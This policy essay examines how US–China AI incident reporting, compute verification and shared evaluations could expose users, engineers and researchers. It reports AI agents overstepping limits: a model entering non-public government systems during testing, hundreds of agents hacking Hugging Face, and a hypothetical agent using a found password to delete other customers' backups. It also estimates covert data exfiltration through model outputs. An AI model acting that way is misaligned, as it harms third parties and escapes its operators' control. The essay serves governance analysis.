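The names of engineers and whistleblowers let investigators ask follow-up questions and judge whether a report is credible, but they also make retaliation possible. Wei and Heim report that fear of identification is one of the main reasons people stay silent, even in systems that promise anonymity. An engineer in Shanghai who told a foreign body about a Chinese model's failure could face a state-secrets charge. An engineer in California could face retaliation against parents who live in Shanghai.

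### Accidents rarely need a user's name

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 had no outside user to identify. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. In July, about 700 of the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other governments would want to know which model was involved, how it escaped its test environment and whether it had stopped. They would also need a contact at OpenAI, but not a customer's identity.

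Even when an accident begins with a customer's request, the customer's identity usually doesn't explain the failure. If an agent deletes a company's database while tidying its files, engineers need to know what instructions and permissions the agent had to fix the problem, but not whether the company publishes an opposition newspaper.

Misuse is different because somebody chose to cause the harm. Wei and Heim mention an AI-assisted fraud of $25.6 million. After a fraud like that, the bank and the police would both want the account holder's name. But a misuse report might use the same words for a thief and for the journalist in the opening example.

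Karson and Koh list misuse by "non-state actors" as a risk that the United States and China share. Governments could agree on that phrase and mean different people by it, since it also covers exile organisations. A report could avoid much of this problem by describing the technique without identifying who used it, for example by explaining how fraudsters cloned a manager's voice.

The boundary between accident and misuse will sometimes be unclear. A user may deliberately push an agent into breaking its limits, or a government that wants to turn an accident into a criminal case may claim that she did. The government sending the report should therefore classify the incident, and a foreign government's disagreement should not be sufficient grounds for releasing the user's details.

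### What nine industries learned about reporting

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The right-hand column below adds what each choice could mean for the people a report exposes.

| Dimension | Choices | Effect on exposure |
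|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Accountability usually needs names, while learning often doesn't |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside groups, governments | Each extra recipient is another place where data can leak |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Security reports are the likeliest to contain a suspect or an unfixed flaw |
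| How far the risk developed | A flaw, a situation that exposes the flaw, a near miss, or actual harm | The less harm there was, the weaker the case for naming anyone |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A legal duty can force a company to send data it would rather withhold |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | This protects the engineer who reports, but not the user in the logs |
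| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing puts data beyond the sender's control |

Wei and Heim find that few systems try to achieve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Wei and Heim call the "gold standard" of voluntary reporting, avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

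Copying the aviation model doesn't guarantee the same result. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would suit AI developers, which compete intensely and share little technical data. Companies hold most of the facts about AI incidents, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned US–China channel has no role for companies.

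Near misses are a large and fairly safe source of information. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An AI agreement could therefore collect much useful evidence from events that nobody has reason to prosecute.

Mandatory reporting works better for severe harm, provided the rules are clear. American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states made an exception for encrypted data, and companies used it to avoid reporting breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Vague rules for reporting AI incidents would create a similar loophole.

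These findings apply only partly to an international agreement. All nine case studies concern systems in the United States, where a person harmed by a report can go to an independent court. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing and attacks on AI systems from their scope. Their framework covers the anonymity of the person who submits a report but has no separate dimension for the privacy of the people described in it. When the recipient is a foreign security service, the people described are in greater danger than the person who submitted the report.

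### China's rule on software flaws

In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued regulations on vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker break into software or hardware. Since September of that year, a company has had to report a vulnerability in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report covers the product's name and version, the technical features of the flaw and its possible effects. The company must also fix the flaw and tell affected users how to protect themselves.

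The rule has a sensible defensive purpose, since a ministry that hears of a flaw early can warn power companies and banks. But the deadline often expires before a patch exists. The regulations also restrict researchers from publishing details early or sharing unpublished flaws with any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

In December 2021, according to Chinese media, the ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe software flaw to it. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw in November in Log4j, a free program that companies around the world use to keep records of what their software does. He had reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j.

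The industry ministry shares the reports with China's national cyber-emergency centre and with the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, according to *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The Ministry of State Security's hackers attack foreign governments and companies, so unpatched flaws are clearly useful to it.

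The evidence about how intelligence officers use the reported flaws is weaker. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the 2021 reporting rule. That inference rests on timing, and the groups could also have found or bought more flaws themselves. Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2017 that a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security tended to be late in publishing flaws useful to Chinese hackers. In 2018, it found that the database's operators had changed some of the publication dates. Together, these studies make it hard to dispute that the ministry has access to reported flaws, but they don't show how many of the flaws reported under the 2021 rule it has used in attacks.

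Other governments also keep software flaws secret or collect reports of them. American intelligence agencies withhold some of the flaws they discover, but US law doesn't require companies to give them every new one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report flaws within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. These reports are less valuable to a spy because at least one attacker already knows about the flaw.

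The drafters of an AI agreement that sent reports of unpatched weaknesses to a Chinese ministry would have to assume that the Ministry of State Security could read them. Delaying the reports until developers had released a fix would help, but perhaps less than it does with ordinary software. Wei and Heim note that developers can't easily patch safety failures in a model, because the failures are probabilistic. A prompt that causes a failure one time in ten before an update might still cause it one time in fifty afterwards.

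The Chinese rule could also make the exchange one-sided. It seems likely to cover AI models that a company sells as software. If it does, a researcher in China couldn't lawfully report an unpublished weakness in a Chinese model to an international incident body. The government could, but it would choose which weaknesses to report.

### How aviation separates accidents from blame

Aviation offers a more encouraging precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency to which almost every state belongs, sets rules for investigating crashes in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under the annex, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Police and courts can still pursue a pilot or an airline, but only in separate proceedings.

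The annex supports this separation by limiting what investigators disclose. They may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or medical records for purposes other than the investigation unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. They also may not publicly name the people involved. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation and notifies the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. The first notice describes the pilot's qualifications but doesn't need to name the pilot.

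An AI agreement could copy much of this by sending technical details only to countries whose companies developed or use the affected model, and by keeping the investigators' records away from prosecutors. The annex also shows that repressive governments will sign rules of this kind, perhaps because their officials and voters also fly.

A government can sign these rules and then break them. The authority that decides whether to release protected records belongs to the government conducting the investigation, so an autocrat may effectively control it. Publication is also hard to enforce. Three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, the Chinese authorities had not published a final report.

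Belarus abused a different part of the aviation safety system in May 2021. Its air traffic controllers passed a false bomb threat to the crew of a Ryanair flight. The plane landed in Minsk, where police arrested the exiled journalist Roman Protasevich. The UN agency investigated and condemned Belarus, but too late to prevent the arrest. Crews act on bomb warnings at once because delay could kill people, and officials who receive an urgent AI alert will feel the same pressure.

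Annex 13 suits AI accidents better than AI misuse. An air crash is usually visible, and most governments agree that it is bad. But they disagree about whether helping readers get past an internet filter is an attack or a public service, and no rule about investigation records can settle that.

### One incident, two reports

Suppose an exile news site in Lisbon asks an AI agent to move its archive to a new web host. The disk fills up halfway through. The agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to open other customers' accounts at the hosting company, and deletes their backups to make room. An engineer at the AI company stops it after 40 minutes. The company could describe this incident in two ways.

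| Part | Full report | Minimised report |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Larch 4.2, running as an agent | Larch 4.2, running as an agent |
| Type of failure | Used a password without permission and deleted data outside its task | Same |
| Harm | Eleven customers lost backups; the Almada dental clinic couldn't take bookings for six hours | Eleven customers lost backups; one health provider lost a service for six hours |
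| Technical cause | After a "disk full" error, the agent treated any password it found as permission | Same |
| Unpatched weakness | A settings file with a particular line of text switches off the permission check; the exact line follows | A settings file can switch off the permission check; disable automatic loading of such files until a fix arrives in nine days |
| Prompts and logs | The complete log, including the archive's folder names and two sources' email addresses | An invented task that produces the same failure on a test server |
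| Account | The editor's name, account number and payment details | A business customer |
| Location | The office's internet address in Lisbon; a data centre in Frankfurt | European Union |
| Reporter | The engineer's name and telephone number | A case number and a monitored mailbox |

The minimised report still shows engineers what the agent did, why it did it and how to protect their own systems for the next nine days, without revealing the news site's sources to its home government.

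Omitting these details limits what responders can do. Without the exact line of text, they can't search their own servers for it or check whether the weakness also affects another company's agent. The invented task may not reproduce the failure reliably, because the original file names might have contributed to it. Responders also can't interview the engineer immediately. They can't tell whether the editor caused the failure on purpose or whether the same account was involved in an earlier incident.

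The company could reduce some of these losses. It could give each account a random code used only in incident reports, so that engineers could link events from the same account without learning whose it was. It would have to change the code regularly, since a long series of linked reports could identify someone. Foreign engineers could also send tests for the company to run on the original log and receive only the results. Both methods would be slower than opening the complete file.

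Speed and raw detail matter most during an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it needed AI models to examine the real attack commands, the code that exploited its systems and traces of the attackers' control software. American models refused to process this material, so the company used a Chinese one, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). A summary would have been little use here, but Hugging Face was the victim and already had the data. Other organisations under attack may need the same technical traces, which the organisation sharing them can often provide without the surrounding prompts or personal details.

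Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that the United States and China might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. Minimised reports would fit that approach. Companies should ideally remove personal data before sending reports even to their own governments, so that officials cannot pass it on.

### When responders do need a name

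An anonymous report is not enough to stop some threats. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to spread a pathogen through a railway station's ventilation system and adds that he will do it on Saturday. Somebody has to find him, and a safety agreement that prevented this would be hard to defend.

The identity of a person involved in an incident should go through a separate legal channel. The incident report would warn other countries about the technique, while the police would handle the name under an agreement that sets out who may ask for it and when an official may refuse. The United States and China signed a legal-assistance agreement in 2000 that allows refusal of politically motivated requests, so even these two rivals already have a basis for such a channel.

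In many emergencies, the user's name wouldn't need to go abroad. If the user lives in the same country as the AI company, that country's police can act on the information. If he lives elsewhere, they need to contact only the country where he is or the one he is threatening, not every member of the agreement.

A fair objection to this arrangement is that legal assistance is slow. An emergency procedure could be faster, but it would need a narrow trigger. The Budapest Convention's second protocol, for example, defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. That would cover a planned attack on a station but not software that gets past a censor. A government can invent an emergency, as Belarus did, so the official who receives the request would also need enough of the original evidence to judge whether the emergency is real.

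A fast police channel also needs its own grounds for refusal. The article of the UN Cybercrime Convention that creates round-the-clock contact points includes none. If an AI agreement simply referred urgent cases to that network, a police officer could still supply a user's name the same night, even if the agreement kept it out of the incident report.

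## Can computing power be monitored without monitoring people?

A government can check how much computing power another country uses to train AI without learning who uses the resulting models. It mainly needs to know how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they ran. But checking what people use AI for requires a person or program to read what they type. A low limit on computing power also brings universities and small companies into a system designed for industrial sites.

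### A training limit and a month of arithmetic

Most proposals to limit AI training set a maximum number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform while they build a model. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. It runs them for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed:

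10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four proposed agreements. One would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and another would ban those above 10²⁵. The other two would regulate runs from 10²⁵ and ban them above 10²⁷. The company's run would be ten times the lowest limit and a hundredth of the highest.

An inspector can get most of this answer by counting chips, without using any user's name or prompts. Even at full speed, the company could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the month. A site with 100 of the same chips would need more than eight years to complete the run.

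The total is only an upper limit on how much computation went into training, though. The same 10,000 chips could spend the month answering chatbot users, so at a site this large an inspector has to find out whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. A company could also split a large training run across several sites that each look too small for it.

Counting operations would not help enforce a rule against using a model to write malware, because a chatbot could use just as many to write malware as to write the exiled journalist's software for getting past a censor. The inspector would need to see the prompts, which may identify the journalist, and the two governments might still disagree about which program was malware.

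### What each method reveals

The table begins with the methods that reveal least about individuals.

| Method | Rule it can check | Whom it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy observation | Governments declare every large data centre | Owners of large sites |
| Chip registry | Every large group of chips has a known owner and location | Owners, including universities if the limit is low |
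| Chip location checks | Chips stay in permitted countries | The owner, who could be an individual if the rule covered home computers |
| Physical inspection | The declared equipment is there and nobody has altered it | Staff, and customers whose records or machines are on site |
| Workload classification | Chips run finished models and don't train new ones | Usually nobody, but perhaps a customer with a recognisable schedule |
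| Customer identification by cloud providers | Nobody exceeds the limit by renting chips under several names | Every customer whom the rule covers |
| Inspection of code, data or user traffic | What developers train models on, or what people use them for | People in the training data, and users whose prompts an inspector reads |

Satellites can find the biggest sites without anyone's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd beside such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An image-recognition program they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

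Electricity records have a similar limit. A site with 100 H100s is hard to pick out because it uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A government searching for such small sites would have to collect meter readings from many firms, which could also help its police find the server room of a banned website. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) points out that detailed information about a power grid is strategically valuable. A rival could use it to plan sabotage.

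A registry covers sites that satellites miss, if owners report honestly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that lists the location, type and quantity of chips in every sizeable cluster, with serial numbers where available and updates at least every 90 days. A rival could use the same list to choose bombing targets. The draft agreement permits cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres as a last resort against a violator, so a government would have reason to worry about who could see the registry. A government could also use the registry domestically to seize an independent university's computers.

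Chips could also report their own location. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, describes how several servers could send a chip signals and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That is precise enough to catch some smuggling but not to identify someone's home. A well-resourced government could defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and answering from somewhere else. Location checks become more dangerous if the same hardware lets an outsider switch the chip off, because whoever controlled the switch could shut down an opponent's servers.

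Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, all with existing technology. They also see who works at a site and how the equipment fits together. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. An intelligence service might also want the engineers' names so that it can recruit or threaten them. Scher and colleagues would let the inspected country approve the members of a team investigating a suspected site, and would forbid inspectors from removing data or storage devices from approved training sites.

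Inspectors can measure power draw and network traffic to tell training from ordinary use. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. An agreement could require slow connections, which would make large training runs impractical without anybody watching what the chips do. Measurement alone is less reliable because, according to Harack and colleagues, inspectors can't yet dependably determine what chips are doing even from detailed power data collected inside a data centre, and a cheat would try to disguise the activity. A rival could still use repeated readings to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially by combining them with the laboratory's job advertisements and publications.

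Customer identification is the first method in the table that directly produces a list of people. Koopmanschap and Barten find it in two of the eight proposals they compare. Its danger depends on the threshold. The run in the example takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour. A rule that covered only customers spending more than 1% of that amount would leave out nearly every exile newspaper. But Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training at 10²² operations, which they calculate 16 H100s could reach in about a week. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost less than $6,000. A cloud provider could keep the names and tell foreign governments only whether any customer had passed the limit, but the provider's own government could still demand the names.

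Inspecting code, data or user traffic reveals the most about how computing power is being used, but it also exposes the most people. Training data can include medical and bank records, and a developer's code contains its trade secrets. Inspecting user traffic is worse, because a ministry that can search prompts for forbidden research can also search them for an opposition leader's name.

### A data centre that neither side can read

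Harack and colleagues, whose report the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2025, propose a way to check computations without showing them to the other government. In the version that relies on narrow-purpose hardware, it would work like this:

1. Both countries inspect the hardware in a data centre and then monitor the building, so that nobody can add a hidden connection.
2. They attach simple devices to its network. Each device converts the data passing through it into a short code called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but if the operator later produced altered data, the code would no longer match.
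3. The inspecting country receives the codes, while the operator keeps the data.
4. The two countries jointly build and guard a separate, neutral data centre, designed so that neither can read what is inside.
5. The operator sends encrypted data there for checking, and the neutral centre confirms that it matches the earlier codes.
6. The centre tests whether the computation followed the rules, such as a limit on training, and releases only the result.

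The devices do one narrow job so that both countries can trust them. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody can examine all of them without destroying the chip. A simpler device can be made with older methods, which the two countries could inspect or carry out together. Harack and colleagues also describe a version that uses security features already present in some AI chips. This version could spread faster, but a skilled government might get around those features.

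None of this is ready for a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might develop the network devices within months, though they don't know what it would cost to install them everywhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that treaty proposals still depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including privacy-preserving verification.

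The most detailed design so far is in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026), which specifies a gateway that would produce codes for everything entering or leaving a data centre. Optical splitters would let the operator confirm that the inspectors receive only those codes. Nobody has yet demonstrated the hardware, although Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a small team could build a trial version in a few months. They also found that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits of data per second in a model's ordinary answers, enough to smuggle out a large model in under three days.

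The design protects users from the foreign government better than from their own. To prove later that its data matches the codes, the operator has to store the full content of the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. A company that would have deleted the journalist's chats after a month might have to keep them for years. The foreign inspector would never read them, but police in the operator's country could demand them with an ordinary production order, and hackers could steal them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, but the operator would still have to keep every record because it can't know which ones inspectors will choose.

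Secret tests create a smaller risk. Harack and colleagues would let the inspecting country hide some tests so that the operator can't prepare for them. But the inspecting country could use a hidden test to find out whether a particular person's name appears in the data, even if the test returned only one word. The two countries could reduce this risk by limiting how many tests each may run and by checking training records but not chat logs. A treaty that only limited training might not require storing users' conversations, as long as inspectors had another way to tell training from chatbot use.

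### A treaty that would monitor researchers

A November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task), potentially for decades. The institute argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto over decisions, and a technical body would run it from day to day.

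| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Permitted training with more than 10²² operations | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with 10²² operations or fewer | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

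These limits are strict enough to stop a developer from repeating the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than most individuals can spend, but a university department could afford them.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers build the same model with fewer chips. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. In an emergency, the body's director could extend the restrictions immediately for 30 days, after which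 the extension would need approval from the United States and China.

Counting chips can't reveal whether someone has had a forbidden idea, so the draft allows researchers to be monitored. American and Chinese officials could interview current and former researchers. The technical body could track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

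An interview with Chinese officials could frighten a Chinese-born researcher who moved to California and criticises Beijing, even if every question was about algorithms, because her parents may still live in China. The draft allows the researcher's home state, in her case the United States, to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, which might protect her. In Beijing, the same rule would put a Chinese official in the room while an American asked a researcher whether his employer was cheating.

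The draft's confidentiality rules conflict. Reports on researchers must protect personal information as far as possible, and the technical body must conceal whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary. But another clause requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden data centre, the technical body would have to conceal her name and also give her government the whole report. The draft forbids retaliation and offers whistleblowers asylum, but she would have to leave China to receive it. Adding an explicit exception for sources' identities to the information-sharing clause would be an easy improvement.

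Scher and colleagues concede that a government could use their treaty for "authoritarian abuse", and they name centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers as the dangerous parts. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards.

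Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close and a treaty could stop it. Even then, it justifies accepting some risk of repression, but not every power in the draft. For example, the United States and China could limit the number of computing operations without letting Chinese officials question emigrants. The research ban is harder to separate from surveillance, because enforcing it requires knowing what researchers are doing.

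### When inspectors' equipment carried a spy's antenna

Authoritarian governments also have reason to fear repurposing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It depended on governments to lend it inspectors and share intelligence. Iraq obstructed it from the start and didn't admit to making biological weapons until 1995.

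UNSCOM began listening to Iraqi officials' communications in 1996 because the officials kept moving documents and equipment before inspectors arrived. The purpose was legitimate, but the security units that hid weapons material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted message about a convoy could help an inspector find a missile part or help a foreign military find him. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had sought information outside its mandate, including Saddam's whereabouts.

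In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence, in a separate operation, had hidden listening equipment in the system that sent pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras to Baghdad. It had used the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM, while the cameras continued to do their official job. Richard Butler, who succeeded Ekéus, had denied that the commission spied for anyone, and he may have believed what he said.

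In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days after Butler reported that it was not cooperating. They hit Saddam's security forces as well as suspected weapons sites, so Iraq had reason to suspect that the inspections had been used to choose the targets. Iraq did not let UN inspectors return for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

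Iraq had also used its complaints about spying as an excuse to hide evidence, and UNSCOM destroyed large quantities of weapons despite the obstruction. But the complaints were partly true, so a Chinese official could cite this case against a proposal to put foreign cameras and network devices in Chinese data centres. An American official could have the same worry about Chinese inspectors in data centres in Virginia.

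The Oxford Martin design addresses part of this fear, because both countries would examine the monitoring equipment before installation. The draft by Scher and colleagues does less. They cite UNSCOM as a precedent for using force against a country that obstructs inspectors. They would also send the technical body's findings, unfiltered, to American and Chinese verification teams that build on each country's intelligence services. Both governments might accept this because each would see the other's information, but smaller members would be exposed without getting the same access in return.

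### Whether privacy lets cheats escape

An inspector who sees only totals and codes will miss some violations. Daley describes how this could unravel an agreement. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is cheating. Politicians in the other country then demand more access, and the first country becomes more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help, since the same software that detects a forbidden training run can extract more secrets from the data.

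But demanding more access can also leave cheating undetected. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The United States wanted inspections because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, while the Soviet Union worried that inspectors might be spies. The two countries failed to agree on this and other points, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, which most needed inspections.

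Much of the cheating that worries governments would also take place outside the monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that roughly a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete the run in the example within a month. Reading more users' prompts at declared data centres would not help find it. Sales records, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious buildings would be more useful.

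At declared sites, protecting privacy can delay the detection of violations. Under the Oxford Martin design, the operator could delay sending its data to the neutral centre and might have copied the finished model elsewhere by the time a test found a violation. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring chip use continuously and demanding a rapid check when the figures don't match the operator's declaration. The check could begin with the training records and extend to user traffic only if a specific question remained. Daley wants independent experts to test in advance how much information such a system leaks, including after repeated questions, and the inspected country to be able to confirm what the inspectors kept.

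As AI improves, governments will find it harder to do without rules on how people use it. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much by themselves. They argue that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. A treaty meant to slow AI-driven research would have to distinguish it from other uses of the same model. Programs could make some of these distinctions without showing users' conversations to a foreign official, but they would still have to read the conversations.

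Training also needs fewer operations over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²² in a little over six years. Under the example's assumptions, training it would go from needing 10,000 chips for a month to needing 16 chips for less than three weeks. Satellites couldn't find a site that small, so a monitoring system would have to cover ordinary businesses and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it worked. Their research bans are meant to stop this decline, but enforcing the bans means watching researchers. A government that wants to keep a strict limit for many years may therefore have to choose between monitoring far more computer owners and monitoring the people who could reduce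 the operations needed for training.

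## How could shared AI evaluations be misused?

Governments could misuse shared AI evaluations in two main ways. A government could include political censorship in a common test's safety requirements, so that a foreign regulator who accepts the result also endorses the censorship. A government could also learn from test materials and results how to get dangerous help from a model, or which model would work best for surveillance. An agreement can reduce both risks by restricting tests to narrowly defined dangers and limiting how much of each test governments hand over.

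### What a Chinese chatbot has to refuse

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid chatbots from producing content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or spreads false information. Companies must assess and register public chatbots that could influence opinion. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, contains the detailed tests. It is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process, so companies have good reason to follow it.

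The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Do other countries share the concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | Partly |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | Mostly |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | Yes, though few call it AI safety |
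| Other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, invading privacy, damaging someone's honour | Mostly, but officials can use "honour" against critics |
| Special services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | Yes |

A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. Testers draw at least 300 of these questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn.

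The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer. They cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", and subjects such as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that testers draw from this set, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. Another test samples at least 1,000 replies, and 90% of them must be free of all 31 risks. The safest reply to a question about the Communist Party's history is therefore one that officials would approve.

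The standard also requires companies to scan what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information". A safety test can thus require monitoring that puts critics at risk.

Many of the other requirements would be unremarkable in Europe or America. Companies need consent to train on personal information, must check models for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to control them), and must let parents limit children's use. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an earlier version as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Georgetown University team that translated it similarly described bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks, and the rules on political questions as specific to China's censored internet.

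The 2024 version also told companies to watch for AI that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing that passage, and its list of 31 risks doesn't name any of these dangers. A test question about growing a pathogen might fall under terrorism or a catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit, but companies don't have to include one. A chatbot that refuses to insult the state could therefore pass with high marks without being tested on whether it can help someone poison people.

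Chinese experts do take such dangers seriously. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework paid more attention to weapons misuse and loss of human control than the first version had. But the framework isn't binding, and they find that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules.

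TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still mixes the two kinds of concern. Its list of model risks puts attacks that make a model output "illegal information" next to models that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities.

### What a recognised pass would endorse

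Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another country's test results instead of repeating the tests. This saves companies money and helps small countries check models they lack the staff to test.

Suppose a school in Europe buys a Chinese chatbot because its national regulator recognises China's safety certificate. A pupil asks about the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and the chatbot refuses to answer or repeats the official Chinese account. The school thought the certificate covered privacy and harmful advice, but it also showed that the company had trained the chatbot not to harm China's national image. The European regulator had accepted this training as evidence of safety.

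Recognition would also help China's regulator justify its decisions at home. A foreign chatbot that answered the pupil's question accurately could fail the same test, and the regulator could then cite other countries' recognition of the test as grounds for blocking it.

Regulators could instead recognise individual tests. For example, both countries might use the same 500 prompts to check whether a model reveals personal data from its training, and each could accept the other's score on that test alone. Regulators would find it harder to agree on a common test for bias or false information, because the judges would first have to agree on which statements are false.

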